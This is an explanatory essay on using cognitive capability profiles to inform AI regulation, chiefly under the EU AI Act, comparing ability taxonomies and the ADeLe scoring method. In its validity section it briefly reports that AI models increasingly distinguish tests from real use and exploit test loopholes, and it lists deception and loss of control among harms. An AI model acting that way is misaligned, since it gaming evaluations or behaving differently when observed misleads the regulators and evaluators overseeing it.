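# Cognitive Capability Profiles as a Tool for AI Regulators

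## What regulators need to know about AI capabilities

A cognitive capability profile gives an AI system a separate score for each of several general abilities, such as reasoning, planning or memory. A single test result and the amount of computing power a developer used for training are more familiar but cruder ways to describe a system. Google DeepMind, the OECD and outside experts working for the Joint Research Centre (the European Commission's science service) have each proposed a framework for creating such profiles, partly with policymakers in mind.

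Regulators need evidence about AI capabilities for at least four decisions. They have to decide whether a law covers a given model and whether the model carries duties beyond the basic ones. They also have to judge whether a developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release, is credible. Much of that argument usually depends on what the system can and cannot do. Finally, they have to decide when AI has changed enough to justify revising a rule, since a rule that suits one year's systems may suit the next year's badly.

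The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives rise to all four. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, explains that the law sorts AI systems by the risks they pose but general-purpose models by what they can do. A profile might help with sorting the general-purpose models.

### Where the EU AI Act depends on capability

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, split the definition into four parts. The model displays "significant generality". It can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Developers can build it into a variety of other products. And its use goes beyond research, development and prototyping before release. The first two parts are claims about capability, and the Act supplies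 no scale for either of them. (The study is one of six by external experts that the European Commission released in October 2025 to inform the law's implementation; none of them is Commission policy.)

In practice, the European Commission starts with training compute, which is easier to measure than capability. Under the indicative criterion in its *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model above the threshold may not qualify if it lacks generality, and one below it may qualify if it can do a wide range of tasks well. The compute figure is therefore enough in ordinary cases, but disputed cases require a judgement of capability.

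Extra duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. The harms that their providers must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), include cyberattacks, incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, the manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and loss of control over the AI itself. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the text in force since July 2026, gives two routes into this category:

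- The model has "high impact capabilities", which someone has evaluated with appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.
- The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

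Under the second route, the Commission weighs the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page gives as examples the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the kinds of input and output, the model's level of autonomy, and the tools it can access. Several of these have little to do with the model's own capabilities.

The same recital explains "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises whenever a developer releases a stronger model, which a fixed compute threshold cannot reflect. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when technical progress makes that necessary.

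Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has also been able to request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. The Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds for an evaluation. The Office may test a model to check the provider's compliance if the information it has already requested is insufficient, or it may investigate systemic risks in a model already classified as having them. On a plain reading, the Office cannot begin testing an unclassified model merely because it suspects the model belongs in the higher category. It would first have to request documents and find them insufficient.

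Once an evaluation begins, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to demand source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging of the evaluators' work. This last power is useful for a test battery because it prevents the provider from recording the questions and training its next model on them.

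The evaluation unit that would do this work had only 36 staff in late July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office began by sending providers letters requesting information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August and reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and adds that some questions concerned independent external evaluations. In November, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers objected in an open letter that the most demanding duties still rest on what providers declare about themselves. The letter, summarised by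 Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. The same objection applies to capability profiles, because a profile that only the developer can produce is still a self-declaration, though a more detailed one.

Regulators also have no official standard to test against. According to the European Parliament note, as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies for standards on general-purpose models and was instead pointing providers to a Code of Practice. Regulators elsewhere have less law to rely on. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

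### Why training compute stands in for capability

The official reason for the 10^25 threshold, given in Recital 111, is that cumulative training compute was one of the relevant approximations of what a model can do when the Act entered into force. This total includes the compute used for pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training), generating synthetic data, and fine-tuning.

The figure is attractive mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. Two officials who check the same records should arrive at roughly the same number, and nobody can compromise it by leaking test questions. Capability tests have none of these advantages, and their results come late. The recital states that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release.

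But training compute now approximates capability less closely. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training. Some of these refine the model for particular tasks. The Act counts the computation used for this, though a modest amount may produce a large gain. Others let the model use more computing power while it is answering, so that it generates intermediate steps before the final answer. The Act's count stops at deployment, so it excludes this computation. The same model, with the same training compute, can fail a hard mathematics problem when it has to answer immediately and solve it when it has time to work.

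Tools have a similar effect. Burden and colleagues note that web search lets a model use information it would not otherwise have, and that a calculator makes up for weak arithmetic. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) adds compression, which lets developers fit capabilities that once needed a data centre into models small enough for consumer hardware. Ansari also observes that the EU threshold does not count computation at the time of use, and neither did the American executive order, since revoked, that set a reporting threshold of 10^26.

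People can reasonably disagree about how far this undermines the proxy. Ansari holds that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. That may well be right about exact rankings, but Bengio and colleagues also found that more computing power in initial training continues to improve models, so the relationship has weakened but not disappeared. Ansari still considers thresholds useful as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look, which seems the right use for them.

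A better compute measure would still be a single number, so it could not show how a system's abilities vary across tasks. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture. Any list of such weaknesses soon goes out of date, but the unevenness matters to regulators because they usually have a particular harm in mind and need to know about the abilities that bear on it.

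### The terms, and a small example

A *model* is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. The Act does not define the word, as Burden and colleagues point out, although many of its duties apply to models. A *system*, which is what people use, combines one or more models with an interface, instructions and often tools. During a test, the model also runs inside software that engineers call the *harness*, which supplies instructions, tools, memory and rules for retrying. Nobody tests a model on its own, because it needs some interface to receive a question. Burden and colleagues therefore suggest that policymakers may need to fix the set of components that a model gets during an assessment.

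An *ability* is a general capacity, such as planning, that evaluators infer from performance on many tasks. A *propensity* is what a system tends to do. One system may be able to write a convincing lie but rarely do so, while another may mislead its users often but clumsily. Some of the harms on the EU's list, especially loss of control, depend on both abilities and propensities, but a cognitive profile covers only abilities.

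A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. A score of 80% on a mathematics benchmark describes performance on those questions, and it may reflect reading and memory as well as mathematics. To build a profile, evaluators give a system several benchmarks or item sets together, as a *test battery*, and rate how much of each ability every item requires. This rating is the item's *demand level* for that ability. The system's *ability score* for each ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, and its *cognitive profile* is the set of these scores.

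The figures below are invented. They use a scale from 0 (the item makes no demand on the ability) to 5 (it makes a very heavy demand).

| Ability | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Planning | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Judging its own confidence | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 |

System A's planning score of 2.3 means that it completes about half of the planning items at that level, so nobody could depend on it for them. Systems A and B have the same average score, and a regulator who saw only the averages would treat them alike, although A reasons far better than B and is much worse at recognising when it is wrong. In a tool that gives medical or legal advice, A's profile may be the more worrying.

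### Validity, coverage and comparability

Whether a regulator can act on this table depends on facts that the table does not contain.

One is *validity*, or whether a score reflects the ability in its label. Suppose that most of the planning items come with three pages of instructions, and that A fails because it loses track of the text. Its planning score of 2.3 would then largely measure reading. A's reasoning score could also be too high, if some of the items were in its training data and it remembered the answers. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. As a result, a model may behave differently after the test, or earn points without having the ability. Recital 111 of the Act similarly calls for thresholds and benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of generality, capability and systemic risk.

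*Coverage* concerns what the tests leave out. The table has no row for memory or for understanding other people, so it is of almost no use to an official worried about manipulation. A missing row means there is no evidence about that ability, though readers can easily mistake it for a low score. A row can also have gaps. If every planning item is a short written puzzle, the score may not predict performance on a project that runs for days and involves other software.

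Another question is *comparability*, or whether two scores on the same scale mean the same thing. If A had a calculator and five attempts at each item while B had one attempt and no tools, the gap between 4.1 and 2.5 reflects differences in both the systems and the test conditions. The same problem arises when one score comes from a developer and the other from the AI Office, or when the scores were obtained two years apart on different editions of the test.

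The four decisions depend on these requirements to different degrees. Deciding whether a model is general-purpose mostly requires coverage, because the definition refers to a wide range of tasks and measuring three abilities well would not be enough. Classification for systemic risk through high-impact capabilities depends heavily on comparability, because the standard is whatever the most advanced models have achieved. A safety case often rests on a claim that a system *cannot* do something, and a low score supports that claim only if the test would have revealed the ability. Deciding whether to revise a threshold requires scores that remain comparable for years while both the models and the tests change.

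## Choosing which abilities to measure

A regulator deciding which abilities to test can choose from at least five published lists. The lists overlap a good deal, but their designers had different purposes and divided cognition into different categories. For instance, planning counts as a kind of reasoning on one list and as an executive function on another, while a third has no scale for it.

### The theory of human intelligence behind the lists

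Several of the lists draw on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which merges a model of human intelligence by the psychologists Cattell and Horn with another by Carroll. The theory has three levels. The top level is a general factor, which accounts for much of a person's performance on many tests. The second level consists of broad abilities, such as short-term memory or reading and writing, and the third consists of narrow ones, such as induction or spatial scanning. Burden and colleagues, whose study for the Joint Research Centre was inspired by the theory, count ten broad abilities and more than 70 narrow ones. They note that many widely used intelligence tests follow this scheme.

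Psychologists built the theory with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, reading and mental rotation. If people who score high on vocabulary usually score high on reading too, but neither score predicts rotation well, the analyst infers that one ability underlies vocabulary and reading and another underlies rotation. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, which is the evidence for a general factor above them.

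The theory therefore describes how people differ. Factor analysis would not find an ability that all adults had to the same degree, however much they relied on it, because there would be no differences to analyse. An AI system might lack such an ability.

The list of broad abilities is also less settled than the theory's reputation suggests. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a table by the psychologist Kevin McGrew that has sixteen, including smell and touch.

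### A ten-part definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which McGrew co-authored, applies the theory to machines more directly than any other work. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches the range and level of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities. It leaves out physical abilities such as motor skills and touch because it aims to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. Each of the ten remaining abilities counts for 10% of an overall AGI score. The table shows the points, out of ten, that the paper gives two OpenAI models for each ability.

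| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Recognising words, comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, working out what others think, adapting to unstated rules | 0 | 7 |
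| Working memory | Holding and changing information in text, sound and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new facts, events and procedures | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas fluently, recalling facts without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, generating and reasoning about images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
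| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting and calculating quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The score more than doubled in the two years between these models, both now old, but neither earned any points for storing new memories.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still gets nine points for speed, and he doubts that anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it retains nothing from one session to the next. Yet a system with zero on memory storage and full marks on everything else would get an AGI score of 90%. This is a serious problem for the total but a much smaller one for the profile, because anyone who reads the ten rows can see the zero.

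A list of abilities taken from an older theory has one advantage for a regulator. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that nobody can narrow such a list after seeing a system's results without declaring the change. A developer that writes its own list could drop an ability on which its system scored badly before publishing the results. The same paper finds the definition unclear about whether a system has to show these abilities unprompted. This matters under the AI Act, whose criteria for systemic risk include a model's level of autonomy.

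### Does the theory transfer to machines?

The most common objection to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is that it relies too heavily on factor analysis. Burden and colleagues also report the complaint that the theory oversimplifies even human cognition. They mention two rival theories, Gardner's multiple intelligences and Sternberg's triarchic theory, which are meant to cover abilities such as creativity, practical problem solving and emotional intelligence.

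The objection is stronger for AI. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that the results of factor analysis depend on who took the tests. Human populations change slowly, so the results remain stable, but the population of AI models changes every few months, and two analyses of language models that appeared only months apart found different factors. This is roughly what one would expect given Zhou and colleagues' finding that a model's knowledge scores depend mostly on its size, whereas its reasoning scores rise when developers train it to work through intermediate steps. In a sample without any models trained this way, knowledge and reasoning could easily look like one ability.

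Some of the human abilities may also mean little in a machine. Zhou and colleagues give working memory and processing speed as examples, but Hendrycks and colleagues assign those two together a fifth of the AGI score.

A regulator that only wants a list of abilities worth testing can sensibly draw on a century of research on people. If it also wants to adopt the theory's claims that these abilities are separate and that a certain number of them exist, it needs new evidence from AI systems, because the human evidence does not carry over.

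### Lists adapted for AI

The Joint Research Centre study and the ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) method both start from a list of fourteen abilities in a 2021 paper by Tolan and colleagues. According to Zhou and colleagues, the list's designers drew on human psychology, animal cognition research and AI, and wanted terms that people would understand and that would also apply to machines. The two projects are not independent, since the four people who wrote the Joint Research Centre study also worked on ADeLe.

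Burden and colleagues cut the fourteen to four, partly to reduce the work for whoever has to run the assessment:

- **Attention and search:** focusing on the relevant parts of a stream of information and finding items that meet given criteria.
- **Comprehension and compositional expression:** extracting meaning from language or other representations, and expressing ideas.
- **Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction:** generalising from examples and learning from instructions or demonstrations.
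- **Quantitative and logical reasoning:** representing quantities and logical relations, and inferring new information from them.

They dropped ten abilities: memory, sensorimotor interaction, visual processing, auditory processing, planning, communication, emotion and self-control, navigation, mind modelling (working out what others believe and want) and metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking). They left out sensorimotor interaction because many cognitively demanding tasks do not require it. They say less about why they dropped the others, and accept that a different selection may be defensible. They regard the four they kept as a minimum for a general-purpose model, and designed the approach to stay relevant for about two years.

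Another reason sight and hearing matter less on this list is that Burden and colleagues treat text, images and sound as channels through which a model can show an ability. Competence in one channel is enough, so a model that reasons well in writing does not lose points for being unable to hear.

The four abilities are a reasonable choice for testing whether a model is general-purpose, as Burden and colleagues set out to do. Reusing them to assess systemic risk would be a mistake, because they leave out mind modelling, planning and metacognition, which are relevant to manipulation and loss of control.

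Zhou and colleagues instead divided the abilities more finely. They took seven of the broad abilities, leaving out those that did not apply to the text models they were testing, such as auditory processing. Splitting some of the seven gave them eleven scales. They split metacognition, for instance, into three: identifying relevant information, monitoring one's own reasoning, and knowing what one does not know. They then added five scales for knowledge, covering the natural, social, formal and applied sciences and everyday life.

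The last two of the eighteen scales measure things that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have already appeared somewhere a model could have memorised it from. Volume is how long the task takes. For example, an item with ten easy additions that must all be right is harder than an item with one, though the arithmetic is no more advanced.

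Each scale has a rubric, a written guide to its demand levels from 0 to 5 and above, with three example questions for each level. In one well-known psychology puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle might rate 4 for mind modelling and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Evaluators can use the rubrics to rate questions from any source, and the meaning of a level does not depend on which other models have taken the test. But the first version has no scale for planning or memory.

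### DeepMind's faculties and the OECD's scales

In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a framework that set out stages on the way to general intelligence. A system's stage depended on how capable and how general it was, with human performance as the main reference point for both, and the framework also had an axis for autonomy. It did not settle how to measure a system's distance from human abilities. The OECD complained in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) that the framework's top level, a system that outperforms all humans at every task, is abstract and hard to measure in practice.

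DeepMind's newer taxonomy tries to fill this gap. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, name ten broad groups of abilities, which they call faculties. Eight are basic:

- **Perception:** taking in and processing information from the environment.
- **Generation:** producing text, speech, movements or computer commands.
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters for the task.
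- **Learning:** acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information over time.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition:** knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
- **Executive functions:** planning, suppressing habitual responses, switching between tasks, and other abilities that serve a goal.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite, which means that they require several basic faculties at once.

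Burnell and colleagues based their list on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models, as well as factor analysis. An injury can remove one ability and leave another intact, which is evidence that the two are separate even if they are usually correlated. Some patients, for example, can no longer learn new facts but can still learn skills by practice.

Burnell and colleagues' appendix divides the faculties into many smaller abilities, and is probably the most useful part for a regulator. It lists confidence calibration, the ability to estimate how likely one's answer is to be correct, under metacognition. It lists persuasion and deception under social cognition, with a note that each could count as a harmful capability in some contexts. Hendrycks and colleagues include neither. Some of the distinctions will be hard to test. Burnell and colleagues call it a failure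 of learning if a system cannot update a fact it already knows, and a failure of memory if it updates the fact and later loses it, but they admit that evaluators may struggle to separate the two.

So far this taxonomy is a plan. The three profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, they also opened a competition to build the tests it lacks.

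The OECD's staff made their list for a different purpose, to show policymakers what AI might mean for work and education. They considered describing AI by the work tasks it can do, but a modern economy has thousands of distinct tasks, most of which draw on several abilities at once, so they chose a small number of abilities instead. The list has nine scales of five levels each, which cover abilities such as language, vision, social interaction, creativity and metacognition, and apply to robots as well as software.

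A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the OECD scales. Level 1 covers problems AI has already solved, and level 5 requires AI to reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between differ in kind, not just in score. To place AI on a scale, experts look for the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. They rely first on test results where available, then on competitions and studies of individual systems, and finally on their own judgement. Another 25 researchers reviewed the scales in late 2024. The OECD still calls them a beta version, and the ratings published with them describe AI as of November 2024.

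Those ratings describe the best that AI in general can do, and the OECD warns that any one system may lack some of those abilities, so the ratings are not cognitive profiles. An official could use them to judge whether AI has changed enough to justify revising a rule, but not to classify a particular model.

### The lists side by side

| List | Purpose | Number of abilities | Reference population | Who assigns the scores | Real systems scored? |
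|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Define AGI and measure distance from it | 10, equally weighted | Well-educated adults | Anyone who gives the tests by hand | Yes, GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| Burnell and colleagues (DeepMind) | Track progress towards AGI | 10 faculties | Representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education | Evaluators, with an independent audit | No, only hypothetical ones |
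| OECD | Inform policy, especially on work and education | 9 scales | Average or expert humans, depending on the scale | Expert panels | Only the state of the art as a whole |
| Burden and colleagues (Joint Research Centre) | Decide whether a model is general-purpose under the AI Act | 14, cut to 4 | A human population, still to be fixed | Evaluators, after a language model rates the questions | Yes, as an illustration |
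| Zhou and colleagues (ADeLe) | Explain results and predict success on new tasks | 18 scales, 11 of them cognitive | None; the scales are absolute | Evaluators, after a language model rates the questions | Yes, 15 language models |

Two lists can use the same label for different sets of abilities. Burnell and colleagues put working memory under executive functions and factual knowledge under memory, while Hendrycks and colleagues treat each as a separate ability. Regulators therefore can't infer a system's "memory" score on one list from its "memory" score on the other.

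### Many abilities or few

A short list of abilities takes less testing and is easier to explain in a legal decision, but a longer list makes it easier to locate a weakness. To decide whether to split one ability into two, regulators can use a check from Zhou and colleagues and ask whether someone can write a question that requires a lot of one and little of the other. If not, people will struggle to tell the two apart, and listing them separately adds nothing.

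Zhou and colleagues measured how demands correlate across the 16,108 questions of the ADeLe battery. Most pairs of scales had low or moderate correlations. Two correlations exceeded 0.8, and both involved the scale for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction. That ability may be hard to isolate with existing questions, although Zhou and colleagues caution that the figures depend on which benchmarks they chose.

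If anyone averages the scores, splitting an ability into more rows gives it more weight. Hendrycks and colleagues split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, so it makes up 20% of the AGI score. If they had counted it as one ability out of nine and scored it at the average of its two halves, GPT-5 would have received 61% instead of 57%. A developer close to a legal threshold would have a strong interest in how the regulator divided abilities into rows.

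### Human abilities or machine abilities

The OECD makes a good case for starting with human abilities. These change little over time, so a scale based on them stays meaningful as AI improves, at least until AI exceeds the whole human range. Officials also understand planning and memory, but would struggle to explain to a court that a model had scored poorly on an unnamed statistical factor.

A list of human abilities can miss abilities that only machines have. Burnell and colleagues mention systems that generate images directly or perceive their surroundings with LiDAR (distance measurement by laser), which people cannot do. They partly adapt their own list to machines by including text perception as a separate ability, because language models receive text directly rather than seeing it on a page.

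A list of abilities based entirely on AI results would avoid the human bias, but it would be unstable in the way Zhou and colleagues describe, and a law cannot easily refer to categories that may change within months. Human terms with additions for machines seem the better choice for legal purposes, provided someone checks whether the abilities are distinct in AI systems.

### Physical abilities

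Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities, while the OECD includes them because many jobs involve handling objects. Burnell and colleagues list motor control under generation but do not cover touch and smell in detail because their importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear.

At the far end, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score that also draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory but gives half its weight to the body:

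generality = 0.5 × (average of the cognitive scores) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

Each score is 0, 0.5 or 1. A text-only model with perfect cognitive scores would get 0.5 overall, and a robot with middling cognitive scores and perfect sensorimotor scores would get 0.75. Both this formula and the AGI score are presented as based on the same theory, which suggests that the theory alone cannot determine whether to include sensorimotor abilities. A regulator of general-purpose models can probably leave them out, since a model can write malware or deceive a user without a body, but a regulator of workplaces or robots needs to measure them.

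### Starting from the decision instead

All of these lists start from mental abilities and leave officials to work out what a score means for them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, sets out eight competing definitions of AGI, and the ten-ability definition is only one of them. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, which the researchers directed, checked and revised.) Others start from practical outcomes, such as economically valuable work, the automation of AI research, or the size of the economic change that AI causes.

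They advise tying policy to concrete events that decision-makers can observe. For example, they say a government should reconsider its assumptions if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. The right trigger depends on the policy. Safety and security rules should respond when a dangerous capability first appears, even if only inside the developer's company. Retraining and unemployment policies can respond to job losses and wages, though governments have to build the programmes in advance.

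There are good reasons to base regulatory triggers on specific dangerous capabilities. Sarma and colleagues note that such capabilities may arrive before AGI under any definition, so a system could look mediocre on most rows of a profile and still help someone design a pathogen. A trigger of this kind also needs no theory of intelligence, and it keeps its meaning when the technology changes. Burnell and colleagues themselves acknowledge that researchers have yet to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance, and that cognitive tests cannot replace trials of a system in the work it will do.

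But someone has to think of the event beforehand, and its definition can be as vague as that of any cognitive ability. Lawyers would argue over what "substantially automated" means, for example. Access to evidence is also difficult, because companies hold the best evidence about AI's role in AI research, such as internal productivity figures, according to Sarma and colleagues. They add that much of what is public comes from researchers with an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution. They still recommend tracking several dimensions of capability, as a profile does, because a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on the other 20%.

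A regulator who fears that a model could carry out a cyberattack unaided can test it directly in a simulated network. If the model succeeds, the regulator has evidence of the danger and grounds to act, whatever the model's profile looks like. If it fails, the regulator learns little about how close it came or whether the next version will succeed. A profile might show that the model reasons well but plans badly and rarely notices its own mistakes. Better planning in the next version would then be a warning about cyberattacks and other harms that require planning, such as a long fraud, though the profile could not establish that an attack would work.

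The sensible order for this regulator is to write down the decision, then the events that would trigger it, then the abilities those events require. In the cyberattack case, planning would be near the top of the list, which rules out relying on the Joint Research Centre's four abilities or the first version of ADeLe alone.

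## Scoring a system and comparing it with people

Once a regulator has chosen a list of abilities, it has to turn thousands of right and wrong answers into one score for each ability. ADeLe, the method of Zhou and colleagues, compares a system with the questions, so a score of 4.2 is a level on its scale of how demanding questions are. Google DeepMind's protocol compares the system with people, so a score of 70 means that it did better than 70% of them. ADeLe can produce a score without testing anyone, but DeepMind's protocol needs a large human sample, and even that is of little use for the hardest questions.

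### From rubric to ability score

ADeLe has seven steps:

1. Researchers write a rubric for each ability.
2. A language model reads every test item alongside every rubric and rates the item's demand on each ability.
3. People rate a sample of the same items, and the researchers check that the model agrees with them.
4. The evaluators run the system on all the items and mark each answer right or wrong.
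5. For each ability, they set aside every item that demands more of something else than of that ability.
6. They plot the system's success rate on the remaining items against the demand level and fit a falling S-shaped curve.
7. They read off the level at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the ability score.

For knowledge, Zhou and colleagues matched the five levels roughly to primary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and postgraduate education. They noticed that about one person in ten could answer a typical level 2 question, one in 100 a typical level 3 question, and so on. They used this pattern as a rule of thumb for the other scales.

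Applying the rubrics by hand is slow. The study's human raters usually took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale. At that pace, one person would need roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to produce the 289,944 ratings in the full battery. Zhou and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and told it to reason step by step before giving a number.

The fifth step excludes items that demand more of another ability than of the one being scored. Suppose an item demands logical reasoning at level 3 but comes with a dense legal document that demands comprehension at level 4. A system that fails it may have reasoned well but misread the document, so the item drops out of the reasoning curve. The item would stay in if it demanded comprehension at level 2 or 3, but at level 3 a failure would count against both abilities. The filter left Zhou and colleagues with only 3,785 of 16,108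 items when they scored a large Llama model from Meta on knowledge of the natural sciences.

The success rates below are invented. They show how one system might do on the items that remain for logical reasoning.

| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

Success falls through 50% somewhere between levels 4 and 5. A straight line between those two points gives the place:

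ability score = 4 + (0.55 − 0.50) / (0.55 − 0.31) = 4 + 0.05 / 0.24 ≈ 4.2

A system with this score still fails 45% of the items at level 4. An official who needs a tool to be right nine times out of ten should read the same curve at 90%, which gives level 2 here.

Zhou and colleagues fit a logistic curve to all the levels instead of drawing a line between two of them, but for these figures the result is also 4.2. Strictly, they define the score as the area under the curve, which matches the 50% point for any system that nearly always succeeds on the easiest items and is somewhat higher for weak systems.

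Zhou and colleagues also add an artificial point to the fit, a success rate of zero at level 20, and give it half of the total weight. This matters more for strong systems. The point changes little if a system fails most items at level 5, but if the system passes most of them, the real data never cross 50%, and the score depends on how the curve falls from level 5 to the assumed zero at level 20. They acknowledge that their battery has very few good items at level 5 or above. Their remedy is a second rubric, running from 5 to 10, for items that reach the top of the existing one.

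Within the range that the items cover, this kind of score has a big advantage over a percentage because it doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. The Llama model answered 62% of those natural science items correctly and got an ability score of 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding more copies of the level 5 items could push the percentage below 40%. The ability score would stay at 4.3, because success at each level would not change. A developer therefore can't raise its score by choosing an easier mix of questions, as long as the demand ratings are right.

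### Do the ratings and predictions hold up?

Zhou and colleagues published their study in Nature in April 2026. In their 2025 preprint, they tested 15 language models: six from OpenAI, five from Meta and four from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They took their test items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. They removed items that looked ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked, then removed about 12% of the remainder because two language models marked an answer differently. A hand check of 100 of the final marks found 98 correct.

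To check the demand ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 items, 50 for each of the 18 scales, with three people rating each item. They measured agreement with an index on which 1 means identical ratings and 0 means ratings as scattered as random ones. Statisticians usually consider 0.7 good enough. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83, with a low of 0.70 for knowledge of the social sciences. After the raters met to settle their larger disagreements, GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86.

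These are good figures, but the raters all belonged to the team that ran the study, so the check does not show that outsiders would read the rubrics the same way, nor does it cover rubrics written later. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, wrote 18 new rubrics and had two models from different companies, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, apply them to nearly 20,000 items. The models' ratings were almost unrelated on two scales, with correlations of 0.09 or less, and Prunty and colleagues dropped both. One covered attention and the suppression of habitual responses, and the other covered remembering to do something later. Correlations on the other 16 scales ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. A regulator that adds a planning or memory scale to ADeLe should expect to repeat the agreement check, and may have to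 drop a scale that seemed sound when it was written.

The stronger evidence for ADeLe is that its demand ratings predict success. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical predictor on the demand ratings of some items and on whether the model had answered them correctly, then tested it on new items. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question, one based on a standard numerical summary of the words and the other a language model fine-tuned for the purpose.

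The table reports AUROC, the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the system got right than to a randomly chosen item it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Summary of the words | Fine-tuned language model |
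|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Items from unfamiliar tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Items from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings do no better than the fine-tuned model, although their predictor trained in four seconds and the fine-tuned model took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. They do better on unfamiliar material, which is what regulators mostly care about, since nobody can test every use in advance. The predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rate by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on unfamiliar benchmarks.

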